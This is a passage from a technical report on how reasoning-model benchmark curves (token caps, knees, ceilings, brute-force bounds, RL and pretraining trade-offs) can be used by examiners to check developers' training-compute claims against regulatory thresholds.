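An examiner can also cap the output, and count unfinished answers as wrong. This doesn't require a new run for every cap. The examiner can run the benchmark once without a limit and apply the caps afterwards:

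accuracy at cap B = correct answers of at most B tokens / all questions

Another method cuts off a single long piece of reasoning at different points. In *LLM Complexity*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had five open models reason for 16,000 tokens, cut the text at points from 1,000 tokens upwards, and told each model to answer from each partial text. Every point on the curve comes from the same reasoning, so random variation between runs affects the curve less. But the method needs the reasoning text, so they left out GPT, Claude and Gemini.

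Finally, an examiner can ask the same question many times and either take the most common answer or count the question as solved if any attempt is right.

| Method | Possible on a closed model? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep the effort settings | Yes | Gives only a few points |
| Set a token target | On some older models | The model may miss the target |
| Cap the output | Yes, including after the run | Unfinished answers count as wrong |
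| Cut one piece of reasoning at several points | No | Tests an interrupted model |
| Sample many answers | Yes | Needs a way to choose between answers |

### Caps and tokens spent

A token cap that is too low can make a good model score close to zero. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 1,319 school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark, with its reasoning mode off in the main runs. It scored 0.08% with a cap of 8 tokens, 51.55% with a cap of 256 and 93.18% with a cap of 1,024. The 256-token cap cut off 59% of the answers, so that score reflects the cap as much as the model.

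This happens in published experiments too. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) tested six small models on auction bidding. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, four of them hit the cap before finishing in 70% to 87% of decisions. With a cap of 4,096, they almost always finished.

Plotting a generous cap causes the opposite error. Verma raised the cap from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, and the average answer grew from 290.4 to 293.3 tokens. An examiner who used the cap as the token axis would record a fourfold increase in inference compute, when the real increase was 1%.

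Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, found the same problem with larger models on multiple-choice questions. Given a budget of 8,192 reasoning tokens, GPT-5.4 used 590 on average and Gemini 2.5 Pro used 1,611. Average use across the four models ranged from 7% to 20% of the budget. Raising the budget eightfold, from 1,024 to 8,192, added only 0.48 to 2.10 percentage points to the scores. The models' token use rose by less than eightfold, so these small gains don't measure the return on eight times the compute. Claude Sonnet 4 used 406 tokens on the smaller budget, and by the paper's figures its use rose by a factor of between 1.8 and 2.9.

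A curve should plot accuracy against the tokens the model spent, and the examiner should separately report the token cap and the share of answers that reached it.

### The usual shape

Most curves rise in a roughly straight line on a logarithmic axis and then flatten. A simple approximation is:

s(T) ≈ the smaller of c and s₀ + m × log₁₀(T / T₀)

Here T is the average number of tokens per question and s(T) is the score. The curve has four features worth reading off:

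- **Starting score (s₀):** the score at T₀, a small number of tokens, with little or no reasoning.
- **Slope (m):** the points gained for each tenfold increase in tokens.
- **Knee:** the token count at which the curve flattens.
- **Ceiling (c):** the score after the curve has flattened.

Suppose a model scores 40% with 500 tokens, gains 30 points per tenfold increase in tokens and has a ceiling of 85%. It needs another 45 points to reach the ceiling, or one and a half tenfold increases, so the knee is at 500 × 10^1.5, or about 15,800 tokens.

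Real curves bend gradually, so the examiner needs a rule for locating the knee. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) places it at the smallest token budget that gives at least 95% of the uncapped score, provided every larger budget does too. By this rule, the curves for GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of harder maths problems, had already flattened at 256 tokens, the smallest budget tested. The AIME curve had no knee because some attempts never reached an answer, which kept the score unstable.

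The way tokens are capped can move the knee a long way. Qwen3-8B scored 8.4% on GSM8K when Verma turned on its reasoning and capped the whole response at 256 tokens, because the reasoning used up the cap before the model could answer. The saturation study capped only the reasoning and then made the model answer. The two results are compatible, but an examiner who compared the curves directly would think that one model was much worse.

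### Six models under the same caps

Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, ran six models on four sets of maths problems without an effective limit and then applied caps to the results. The scores are percentages:

| Model | Average tokens, no cap | Score, no cap | 32K cap | 16K cap | 8K cap | 2K cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 4,844 | 91.4 | 91.4 | 90.4 | 73.8 | 31.1 |
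| Qwen3-Next | 8,619 | 89.4 | 88.0 | 77.3 | 60.2 | 27.7 |
| GLM-Air | 12,125 | 89.0 | 86.1 | 71.7 | 49.6 | 10.6 |
| Hunyuan3 | 12,384 | 89.6 | 81.5 | 70.7 | 60.6 | 35.7 |
| Step-Flash | 13,907 | 87.3 | 80.2 | 71.7 | 63.2 | 40.9 |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 18,099 | 92.2 | 80.0 | 55.9 | 38.5 | 7.8 |

The ranking of the models depends on the token cap. Without a cap, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen-3.6-Plus score less than a point apart, but Qwen uses 3.7 times as many tokens. With a cap of 8,000 tokens, Gemini leads by 35 points. With a cap of 2,000, Step-Flash ranks first, although it has the lowest score of the six models without a cap.

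By the 95% rule, the accuracy curve for Gemini-3-Flash reaches its knee at the 16,000-token cap, and the curves for Qwen3-Next and GLM-Air reach theirs at 32,000. The curves for the other three models have not flattened by 32,000.

The slope depends on whether the horizontal axis shows the token cap or the average number of tokens spent. Gemini gains 59 points between the 2,000 and 16,000 caps, or 66 points per tenfold increase in the cap. But the average number of tokens spent, counting each cut-off answer at the length of the cap, rises only from 1,836 to 4,802, so the same gain works out to 142 points per tenfold increase in tokens spent.

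Wu and colleagues reduce a curve to one number by averaging accuracy over a logarithmic token axis. Between caps of 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, the average is about 61% for Gemini and 33% for Qwen-3.6-Plus. The average depends on the range of budgets, and the gap between the models would narrow if the range extended to 256,000 tokens.

Applying a cap afterwards shows how long the model's correct answers were, but not how well the model would have done if it had aimed for a shorter answer. A model that always wrote exactly 5,000 tokens would score zero at every cap below 5,000 and get its full score at 5,000, even if the last 4,000 tokens were useless. For a closed model, an effort sweep gives better evidence of what the additional reasoning achieves.

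### Curves measured in FLOP

A curve of accuracy against tokens can't show whether a small model with long reasoning uses more compute than a large model with short reasoning. Prucs and colleagues therefore plotted accuracy against FLOP per question for 19 open models. They let every model stop naturally, which avoids most of the problems with caps.

The best scores again rose in a roughly straight line on a logarithmic axis and then flattened. They flattened below 10¹⁶ FLOP on GSM8K and MATH-500, but AIME and the science questions in GPQA Diamond needed considerably more. The 10¹⁶ figure is a loose upper bound, since a model with 8 billion active parameters could generate well over 100,000 tokens with that much compute, even allowing for attention.

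Most points on these plots represent different models, so the slope combines the effects of model size, training and reasoning length. We can't infer from the slope what would happen if one of the models reasoned for longer. The exception is OpenAI's gpt-oss family, which Prucs and colleagues ran at low, medium and high effort.

They also divided each model's average accuracy by the logarithm of its FLOP per question, and found that this efficiency score rose between mid-2023 and mid-2025. A model that used 10¹⁵ FLOP per question instead of 10¹⁴ for the same accuracy would score only about 7% lower, so the trend mostly reflects better accuracy.

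### Which features could depend on training compute?

The **starting score** is the most obvious candidate, because reasoning adds little to it, but it can be hard to measure. Preet and colleagues asked GPT-5 not to reason, but it still reasoned on 18.2% of questions, using an average of 1,369 tokens on each of them. They detected this from the token counts and excluded GPT-5 from their comparison of reasoning on and off.

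A starting score can also understate what a reasoning model has learned. GPT-5.4 didn't reason at all when told not to, and scored 61.2%. Llama 4 Maverick, an open Meta model with 17 billion active parameters, scored 63.6% on the same questions. An examiner who used only these starting scores would have placed GPT-5.4 slightly below Maverick, but GPT-5.4 scored 73.9% with reasoning on.

A higher starting score also doesn't always mean more training compute. On the questions given to both models, Maverick scored 62.4% without reasoning and the older Llama 3.1 405B scored 52.4%, although the older model has 24 times as many active parameters. Architecture and training data also affect the score.

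The **slope and the knee** are much weaker candidates, because developers can change them late in training. *Settle* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to recognise when to stop reasoning. Under a cap of 4,096 tokens, the model's accuracy rose from 87.70% to 94.73%, while its average token use fell from 3,115 to 2,904. *Masked Self-Distillation* (2026) trained the same base model further and shifted its whole curve to the left. With 4,000 tokens, the new version solved about 80% of the problems, while the original solved fewer than 50%.

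Zeng and colleagues got a similar result with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. After reinforcement learning on 40,000 maths problems, its average response fell from 6,252 tokens to 1,476, while its score rose from 61.9% to 62.7%. None of these three projects repeated the model's pretraining. A model that needs few tokens may have had a large pretraining run, or its developer may have trained it to be brief.

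The shape of the curve also depends on the questions. For each model, Wu and colleagues ranked 12 algorithmic tasks by the average height of the model's curve, and the average correlation between models' rankings was 0.83. An examiner should therefore compare slopes and knees only between curves measured on the same questions.

The **ceiling** is more likely to reflect training compute. Prucs and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning can't compensate when a problem is beyond a model's basic abilities, and more training might extend those abilities. But the benchmark has to be hard enough to show the effect. Zeng and colleagues' six models all scored between 87% and 92% without a cap, which leaves little room for differences in training to appear. Reinforcement learning may also raise the ceiling, so a high one wouldn't necessarily indicate more pretraining.

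The benefit of turning reasoning on varies widely. In Preet and colleagues' tests, reasoning raised accuracy by 12.7 points for GPT-5.4 and 2.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4. Claude scored 68.11% both without reasoning and with the smallest reasoning budget.

### Can more reasoning make a model worse?

"Overthinking" is researchers' term for reasoning that continues after it has stopped being useful. Zeng and colleagues describe a model that used about 700 more tokens rechecking a step it had already confirmed. In another example, an 8-billion-parameter model took 3,243 tokens to simplify an expression because it worked through the same calculation twice. A version trained to be concise reached the same correct answer in 685 tokens.

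In these examples, overthinking wastes compute without lowering the score. It is harder to show that overthinking causes errors. Wrong answers are usually longer than right ones, but hard questions produce both long reasoning and mistakes, so the examiner has to compare answers to the same questions at different reasoning lengths.

When Verma did this on GSM8K, raising the cap from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens changed one of the 1,319 answers from correct to wrong and corrected none. One changed answer is far too little to establish a real decline.

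Sharper drops in accuracy can occur when a model reaches its output limit. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) tested models on a guessing game. Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort used 30,000 to 61,000 tokens on a single call, and it sometimes reached its 64,000-token output limit before finishing its answer. The researchers switched it to medium effort, where it beat two other models running at high effort. An examiner who saw only the scores might conclude that high effort had damaged the model's reasoning, when the output limit had cut off some of its answers.

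### Reasoning and brute force

A straight line on a logarithmic axis can look more impressive than it is. If ten times as many tokens take a model from 50% to 60%, reaching 70% takes a hundred times the original number. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that brute force produces the same shape. He cites *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), which ran models up to thousands of times on each problem and kept the best attempt. Its curves were also close to straight between scores of about 20% and 80%.

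It is easy to see why with an invented benchmark. If a model has a chance p of solving a question in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose the benchmark has five equal groups of questions, with chances of 30%, 10%, 3%, 1% and 0.3%:

| Attempts per question | 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions solved at least once | 9% | 21% | 40% | 58% | 77% | 91% |

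From 3 attempts to 100, each step adds 18 or 19 points. This would look like steady progress on a logarithmic axis, although no attempt is better than the one before. Repeated attempts solve the easy questions first, then each harder group in turn.

Brute force does have a limit, which gives the examiner a partial test. If a model scores s with one attempt per question, then:

score after k attempts ≤ 1 − (1 − s)^k

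The two sides are equal only if every question is equally hard. If a model's score rises faster than this bound as it uses more tokens, repeated attempts can't explain the gain.

*Settle* provides suitable data, because the researchers made the model answer when it reached the cap. The original Qwen3-4B scored 80.77% with an average of 2,314 tokens and 95.23% with 4,829, or 2.09 times as many. Brute force with 2.09 times the tokens could reach at most:

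1 − (1 − 0.8077)^2.09 ≈ 96.8%

The real score is below this limit, so the curve alone doesn't rule out brute force. But the limit is generous, because it assumes that all questions are equally hard and that a checker always recognises a correct answer. With a normal mix of easy and hard questions, repeated attempts would probably do worse than the longer reasoning did. Ord is right that the curve's shape can't settle whether brute force explains the score.

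An examiner could compare low and high effort directly by running the model repeatedly at low effort until it had used as many tokens as one high-effort run, then comparing the scores. Scoring only the most common answer to each question would show what a user could achieve without a way to check answers, while counting a question as solved if any attempt was correct would show the best possible result. This test works on closed models, and Ord recommends that developers plot brute-force results beside their own.

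Ord also asks for curves that overlap in inference compute. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, the model scored up to 88% on the ARC-AGI puzzles, compared with 32% for o1. But the high-compute version of o3 used more than 1,000 times as much inference compute as the low-compute version of o1, and even the lower-compute o3 run used more than 10 times as much. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for the benchmark. Without results at the same level of compute, nobody outside the company could tell how much of the gain came from a better model.

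### ARC Prize's cost plots

ARC Prize, the organisation behind those puzzles, now publishes plots of score against cost per task. According to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, each line connects one model's results at different reasoning levels, and the lines typically level off as reasoning time increases. The separate points for models without extended reasoning resemble starting scores.

One example is the open model in ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, from July 2026:

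| Effort | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 84.0% | 46.0% |
| High | 87.0% | 56.0% |
| Max | 89.0% | 61.4% |

The model is near its ceiling on the older, easier ARC-AGI-1, where it gains only 5 points between low and max effort. It is still improving with more effort on ARC-AGI-2, where it gains 15.4 points, more than half of them between low and high.

By the formula above, repeated attempts at low effort could in principle raise the score from 46.0% to 61.4% with about 1.5 times as many tokens, so the 15.4-point gain passes the brute-force test only if it took fewer tokens than that. Individual results are also noisy. On at least three of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the model succeeded at high effort but failed at both low and max.

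Cost can stand in for compute along a single model's curve, but not between models or dates. The winning entry in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 per task. DeepSeek's model scored 61.4% at $0.04, although on a different hidden set of puzzles. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning competition score had reached 91.25% by December 2026.

Some of ARC Prize's rules also affect the curves. ARC Prize marks unfinished tasks as wrong, which can lower scores in the same way as a cap. According to its notes, the leaderboard shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. A plot that followed this rule would omit the most expensive part of the curve, including the 62.7% score that cost $26,000 in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

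The software around the model matters even more on ARC-AGI-3, which uses interactive games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled, with the same training compute, when the model could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long conversations. ARC Prize now uses two test setups, a standard one that carries forward the model's own notes and a "provider adapter" that also preserves its reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% on ARC-AGI-3 came from the adapter, so an examiner shouldn't put it on the same curve as GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% from the standard setup.

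## How much training compute can extra reasoning stand in for?

An examiner has to convert the points a model gains from longer reasoning into training compute before using them in a compute check. The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to give the same improvement.

### How Ho and Berg calculated the gain

In August 2025, Ho and Berg of Epoch AI estimated the gain for several early reasoning models. They fitted the usual sigmoid to one family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and read off the pretraining compute that matched the reasoning model's score. They then divided by the training compute of its probable base model, which did not reason:

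compute-equivalent gain = compute read off the curve / compute of the base model

The gain therefore measures how far the benchmark method overestimates a reasoning model's training compute.

OpenAI would have needed about nine times GPT-4o's pretraining compute to match o1's high-effort score on GPQA Diamond without reasoning. Ho and Berg think the reasoning models they studied probably used less than 20% more training compute than their base models.

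They repeated the calculation on two sets of competition maths problems and for the step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The estimates ranged from about 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. Even for one model, the gain varied between benchmarks. With a budget of 64,000 tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times as large on mock AIME problems as on GPQA Diamond.

Reasoning made essentially no difference to scores on about a tenth of the benchmarks in Epoch's collection, so the gain there was about 1. It barely helped on GeoBench, where models guess where a photo was taken, or on a test of creative writing. Scores on most other benchmarks rose by more than 5 percentage points.

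Ho and Berg call these estimates highly uncertain, partly because the division depends on choosing the right base model. If the true base model used twice as much compute as the assumed one, the gain would be half as large. They assumed that OpenAI built o3 on GPT-4o but thought GPT-4.1 was also quite possible. Kourabi and Patel later reported that o1 and o3 both use GPT-4o as their base, which supports the assumption. For Claude, Ho and Berg treated 3.7 Sonnet as 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training, because Anthropic had called the version without extended thinking an upgrade of 3.5 Sonnet.

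The gain also depends on how long the model reasons. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 2 to 3 times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet, and extended thinking multiplied its output by another 10 to 20. So the full gain came with roughly 20 to 60 times as many tokens. Ho and Berg attribute about half of the gain to longer reasoning, while Ord's *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* puts that share at 63% to 92%, depending on the benchmark.

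### What a tenfold gain does to a check

Suppose a developer truthfully reports 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. With a gain of 10 from reasoning, its model would score like one trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An examiner who ignored the reasoning would place the model above the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and suspect the developer of hiding 90% of the compute.

Dividing the estimate by 10 gives the right answer in this example, but the true gain could be ten times smaller or larger. The benchmark method has its own error, up to a factor of 5 at the 90% level. If we treat the range of 1 to 100 as a 90% interval too, and the two errors as independent, the combined error is:

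10^√(1² + 0.7²) ≈ a factor of 17

If the corrected estimate were 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the actual training compute could then be anywhere from 1.8 × 10²³ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the estimate couldn't show whether the model had passed the threshold.

The correction works fairly well for GPT-5. It lowers the earlier estimate of GPT-5's training compute from about 13 times GPT-4.5's to 1.3 times, which is close to Epoch's conclusion that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. But because the correction is so uncertain, this one success is weak support for it.

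### Earlier estimates of the trade-off

Researchers measured the tradeoff between training and inference compute before reasoning models existed. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 models to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. The models could search through more or fewer moves before playing. A model trained with ten times as much compute could play equally well with about one-fifteenth as much search.

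Jones had expected search to improve play with much less compute than training. He explains the near-equal rate by saying that search has to find a good move in one position, while training has to prepare the model for every position.

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) studied several techniques, including generating many answers and choosing among them. As a rule of thumb, they estimated that a developer could cut training compute by a factor of 10 by using 10 to 100 times as much inference compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their warning that the trade-off varies too much between techniques and subjects to give a precise general figure.

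Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, compared a version of Google's PaLM 2 with a model about 14 times larger on competition maths. The smaller model could revise its answers or search for better ones, while the larger one answered once. They gave both the same total compute, including training and all expected use, which lets the smaller model multiply its inference compute by:

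k = M + 3(M − 1) / R

Here M is the size ratio and R is the number of tokens the model will generate in use, divided by the number of pretraining tokens. For M = 14:

| R | Extra inference allowed for the smaller model |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times |
| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 22 | 16 times |

The smaller model often won on easy and medium questions, especially when R was low. On the hardest questions, extra inference helped very little, and using the compute to train a larger model worked better. Since Snell and colleagues kept the training data fixed, a model 14 times larger needed 14 times the pretraining compute. For the same model on the same benchmark, the compute-equivalent gain could therefore be above 14 on easy questions and far below 14 on hard ones.

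### A measurement from 2026

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, August 2026) combines token counts from Artificial Analysis with Epoch's estimates of training compute. It groups models by training compute, averages the ten best scores at each level of token use, and finds how many tokens each group needs to reach 70% on GPQA Diamond. Models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens for the benchmark, and models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million.

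The token counts differ by a factor of 14.4, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, not the 1.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of 25) that Ruiloba Portilla gives. The corrected factor is almost the same as the 15 that Jones found in Hex and is still within Villalobos and Atkinson's range.

The difference in inference FLOP is probably smaller than the difference in tokens. If developers divide a tenfold increase in training compute evenly between model size and training data, the model becomes about 3.2 times larger and each token takes about 3.2 times as much compute. The less-trained models would then generate 14.4 times as many tokens for the same score but use only about 4.5 times as much inference compute.

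This compares groups of different models rather than experimenting on one model, so the groups may differ in age and training methods as well as compute. Many training-compute figures for closed models are estimates, and the comparison is partly circular where Epoch derived them from benchmark scores.

### Why there is no single exchange rate

On a logarithmic scale, the exchange rate is a ratio of two slopes:

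tenfold increases in inference per tenfold increase in training = a / m

Here a is the number of points gained from ten times as much training compute, and m is the number gained from ten times as many tokens. Denain estimates that a is about 12 points on GPQA Diamond. If a model gains 10 points from ten times as many tokens, it needs 1.2 tenfold increases in tokens, or about 16 times as many, to match a tenfold increase in training compute. If its curve has begun to flatten and it gains only 3 points, it needs four tenfold increases, or 10,000 times as many tokens. Once the curve is flat, extra tokens can't substitute for training compute.

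The rate therefore depends on how far the budget has already been raised. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores level off in every release period studied, although newer models generally keep improving up to a higher token count. Ord guesses that the slope also falls once reasoning exceeds the model's context window, about a million tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the system then has to compress its earlier work.

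How much training compute extra reasoning can replace also depends on **the task**. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and the larger model used about nine times as much training compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as many points as the smaller one for the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests tool use in conversations with customers, the smaller model gained more. These ratios are rough because each model's rate of gain was estimated from only two effort settings. Where the larger model gains more from extra reasoning, a smaller model can't catch up just by reasoning for longer.

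**Whether answers can be checked** affects how much training compute extra inference can replace. If a program can test each answer using little compute, the model can keep trying until one passes. For such tasks, Villalobos and Atkinson thought a million times more inference compute could replace a factor of 1,000 in training compute. That rate is no better than their usual one, but the total saving is much larger than the factor of 10 they expected from most single techniques.

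*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) gives an extreme example from maths. With extra inference compute, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model did better on MATH-500 and AIME problems than Llama 3.1 405B, which is 135 times larger and used ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Across the paper's comparisons, small models used 100 to 1,000 times less total compute, including pretraining.

A theoretical analysis in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) helps explain why extra reasoning can't always stand in for training compute. In its simplified model, a system generates several candidate answers and a reward model chooses one. Extra candidates help more than extra training data only if the reward model is accurate and the task is easy enough, and this advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

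### Ord's comparison with reinforcement learning

All these rates compare inference mainly with pretraining. Developers of reasoning models also spend training compute on reinforcement learning (RL). Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that replacing inference with RL is much harder, taking about 10,000 times more RL compute to match the benefit of 100 times more inference compute.

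The estimate comes from charts that OpenAI published when it launched o1 and o3. They show scores on AIME problems:

| Chart | Increase in compute | Change in score | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, inference | 100 times | 20% to 80% | 30 |
| o1, RL | 100 times | 33% to 66% | 16.5 |
| o1 and o3, RL | 10,000 times | 26% to 88% | 15.5 |

RL has about half the slope of inference, so the same improvement takes twice as many tenfold increases, which makes the RL factor the square of the inference factor. The 10,000 is a round number, and using the slopes in the table, a rise from 20% to 80% would take 4,300 to 7,400 times as much RL compute.

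Ord checked this rule against later models. OpenAI used about ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and o3 needed about a third as many tokens for the same score, as the rule predicts. GPT-5 also needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on two benchmarks. That would fit another tenfold increase in RL compute, but Ord inferred that increase from the token pattern itself, so GPT-5 isn't independent evidence for the rule.

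Ord then estimated how much RL compute would match a 100-fold increase in pretraining, roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* equates 10 times more inference with about 3 to 10 times more pretraining. Using a value within that range, Ord equated 100 times more pretraining with 1,000 times more inference, and therefore with a million times more RL. The result is very sensitive to the conversion from pretraining to inference. With Jones's factor of 15 times more inference per tenfold increase in pretraining, it would be 225 times more inference and about 50,000 times more RL.

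### Objections to Ord's estimate

In Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a researcher agrees that longer reasoning is often more efficient than more RL but recommends treating the 10,000 figure "with a grain of salt", partly because Ord read the slopes from a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis. Ord had found a version of the o1 chart with relative compute marked, which confirms the 100-fold range but gives no FLOP figures.

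Epoch AI also points out that better algorithms can change the slope. In one study at much smaller scales than o1, a newer RL method had more than twice the slope of an older one. Doubling the slope in Ord's data would make RL as effective as inference, and the 10,000 figure would fall to about 100.

A reader raised another problem in the discussion of *How well does RL scale* (2025), an online version of Ord's essay, arguing that RL raises the level at which the accuracy curve flattens, so a model with more RL can solve problems that an earlier version couldn't solve with any amount of reasoning. Ord agreed that RL lets models make good use of longer reasoning, but stressed that users still have to pay for it.

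Another reader noted that RL's low information content per FLOP can't by itself explain the shallow slope. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining, its curve would shift to the right without becoming flatter. Longer attempts would flatten it. During DeepSeek-R1's training, responses grew steadily from about 500 tokens to 9,000. When length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times as much compute allows only 10 times as many steps.

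That reader guessed that matching a 100-fold increase in pretraining would take 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL, rather than a million times more. Developers could improve the rate further by limiting the length of attempts.

In February 2026, a commenter on another copy of Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) objected that public comparisons between models mix changes in the base model, the later training and the test settings. This is a serious problem for comparing o3 with GPT-5, but less so for the charts of a single model during training.

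### A controlled experiment

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training their own models. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, taught them to write out possible moves, and then used RL on chess puzzles. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, the score followed this equation:

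score = f(pretraining loss) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ RL compute − log₁₀ reference compute)

Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, N is the number of parameters and T is the number of pretraining tokens. The slope g rises mainly with T, so the same increase in RL compute helps a model with more pretraining more. A 1-billion-parameter language model showed the same pattern on maths after pretraining on 10 to 200 billion tokens. If this holds for much larger models, Ord's rate can't be a constant.

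The best share of compute for RL also rose with model size, from about 20% at 50 million parameters to 28% at 680 million, according to the fitted equation. We can't use these shares to judge a commercial developer's claim, because the calculation stops at 10²¹ FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the EU threshold.

The study also suggests a way to separate the effects of RL from those of pretraining. RL consistently raised the chance of solving a puzzle in one attempt. For the larger models, it barely changed the chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts, and additional pretraining often improved that chance more. An examiner could run a similar test on a closed model, but nobody has calibrated it for estimating pretraining compute.

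### Claims about RL budgets

Ord's rule gives an examiner a rough prediction to test. If a developer says it used ten times as much RL compute on the same base model, the new version should need about a third as many tokens for the same score.

However, a fall in token use is poor evidence of a larger RL budget, because developers can train a model to be brief. Under Ord's rule, the 4.2-fold fall in Zeng and colleagues' experiment would imply an 18-fold increase in RL compute. Comparing different models is even riskier. Epoch AI reports that o4-mini used 43 million tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used only 5 million that December. The rule would imply a 74-fold increase in RL compute.

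Even a correct estimate of the increase in RL doesn't give total training compute, because that depends on the starting budget. Suppose a developer spends 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on pretraining:

| RL compute (FLOP) | Total training compute (FLOP) | Tokens needed for the same score, by Ord's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²² | 5.05 × 10²⁴ | 30,000 |
| 5 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²⁴ | 9,500 |
| 5 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 3,000 |
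| 5 × 10²⁵ | 5.5 × 10²⁵ | 950 |

Each row represents the same proportional improvement, but the first tenfold increase adds 9% to total training compute and the last multiplies it by 5.5. In the third row, the model reaches the EU threshold.

The launch of xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025 shows how hard such claims are to test. A chart suggested that xAI had used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining, but it included no figures. If RL had actually used a tenth as much compute as pretraining, the chart would have overstated RL compute tenfold and total training compute by a factor of 1.8. By Ord's rule, the model would have needed about three times as many tokens to reach the same score with the smaller RL budget. But an outsider would have had no version of Grok 4 with a known RL budget to compare it with.

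## Does comparing models at equal inference budgets restore the link to training compute?

Reasoning compute doesn't convert to training compute at a fixed rate, so an examiner may prefer to compare models on the same questions with the same inference budget. Any difference between their scores may then reflect training, since longer reasoning can't explain it.

### Five kinds of equal budget

An examiner could give both models the same:

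- number of tokens per question
- number of FLOP, which lets a model with fewer active parameters generate more tokens
- amount of money, at list prices
- number of seconds
- share of human cost, meaning a fixed percentage of what a person would charge for the task.

The choice of budget unit can change which model scores higher. Two invented models, Large and Small, can serve as an example. With 1,000 tokens, Large scores 52% and Small scores 40%, and each gains 20 percentage points for every tenfold increase in tokens. Large has 200 billion active parameters, costs $15 per million output tokens and generates 50 tokens a second. Small has 20 billion active parameters, costs $5 per million and generates 250 tokens a second. Large always gets 4,000 tokens, and Small gets as many as the same budget allows.

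| Equal budget | Tokens for Small | Large's score | Small's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 4,000 | 64% | 52% |
| 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP | 40,000 | 64% | 72% |
| $0.06 | 12,000 | 64% | 62% |
| 80 seconds | 20,000 | 64% | 66% |
| 1% of a human cost of $6 | 12,000 | 64% | 62% |

Small wins whenever the budget gives it more than about four times as many tokens as Large. Suppose Large's training run used 10 trillion tokens and Small's used 100 trillion. Each run then took 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so neither model's wins are evidence of more training compute.

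Equal token budgets are usually best for checking a training-compute claim. An equal-FLOP budget would penalise a larger model for using more compute per token, even though its size is part of its training compute. It also requires active parameter counts, which outsiders don't have for closed models. Budgets based on price or speed depend too much on how the provider runs its service. However, equal token budgets favour developers who spent their training compute on a larger model instead of more data, as Large's developer did.

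A token budget has to specify which tokens it counts. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, counts input, output and reasoning tokens together. If a model read 100 tokens for every token it wrote, as Claude Fable 5.2 did on the Intelligence Index, a budget of 10 million would cover only about 99,000 tokens of output.

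### Larger tasks need more tokens

A budget also has to suit the size of the task. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Greenblatt (2026), of the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that inference costs have risen for two reasons. Models now complete larger tasks, which would also take a person longer, and they may use more compute on a task of a given size. Greenblatt counts only the second as inference scaling, and measures it by the model's cost as a share of what a person would cost for the same task.

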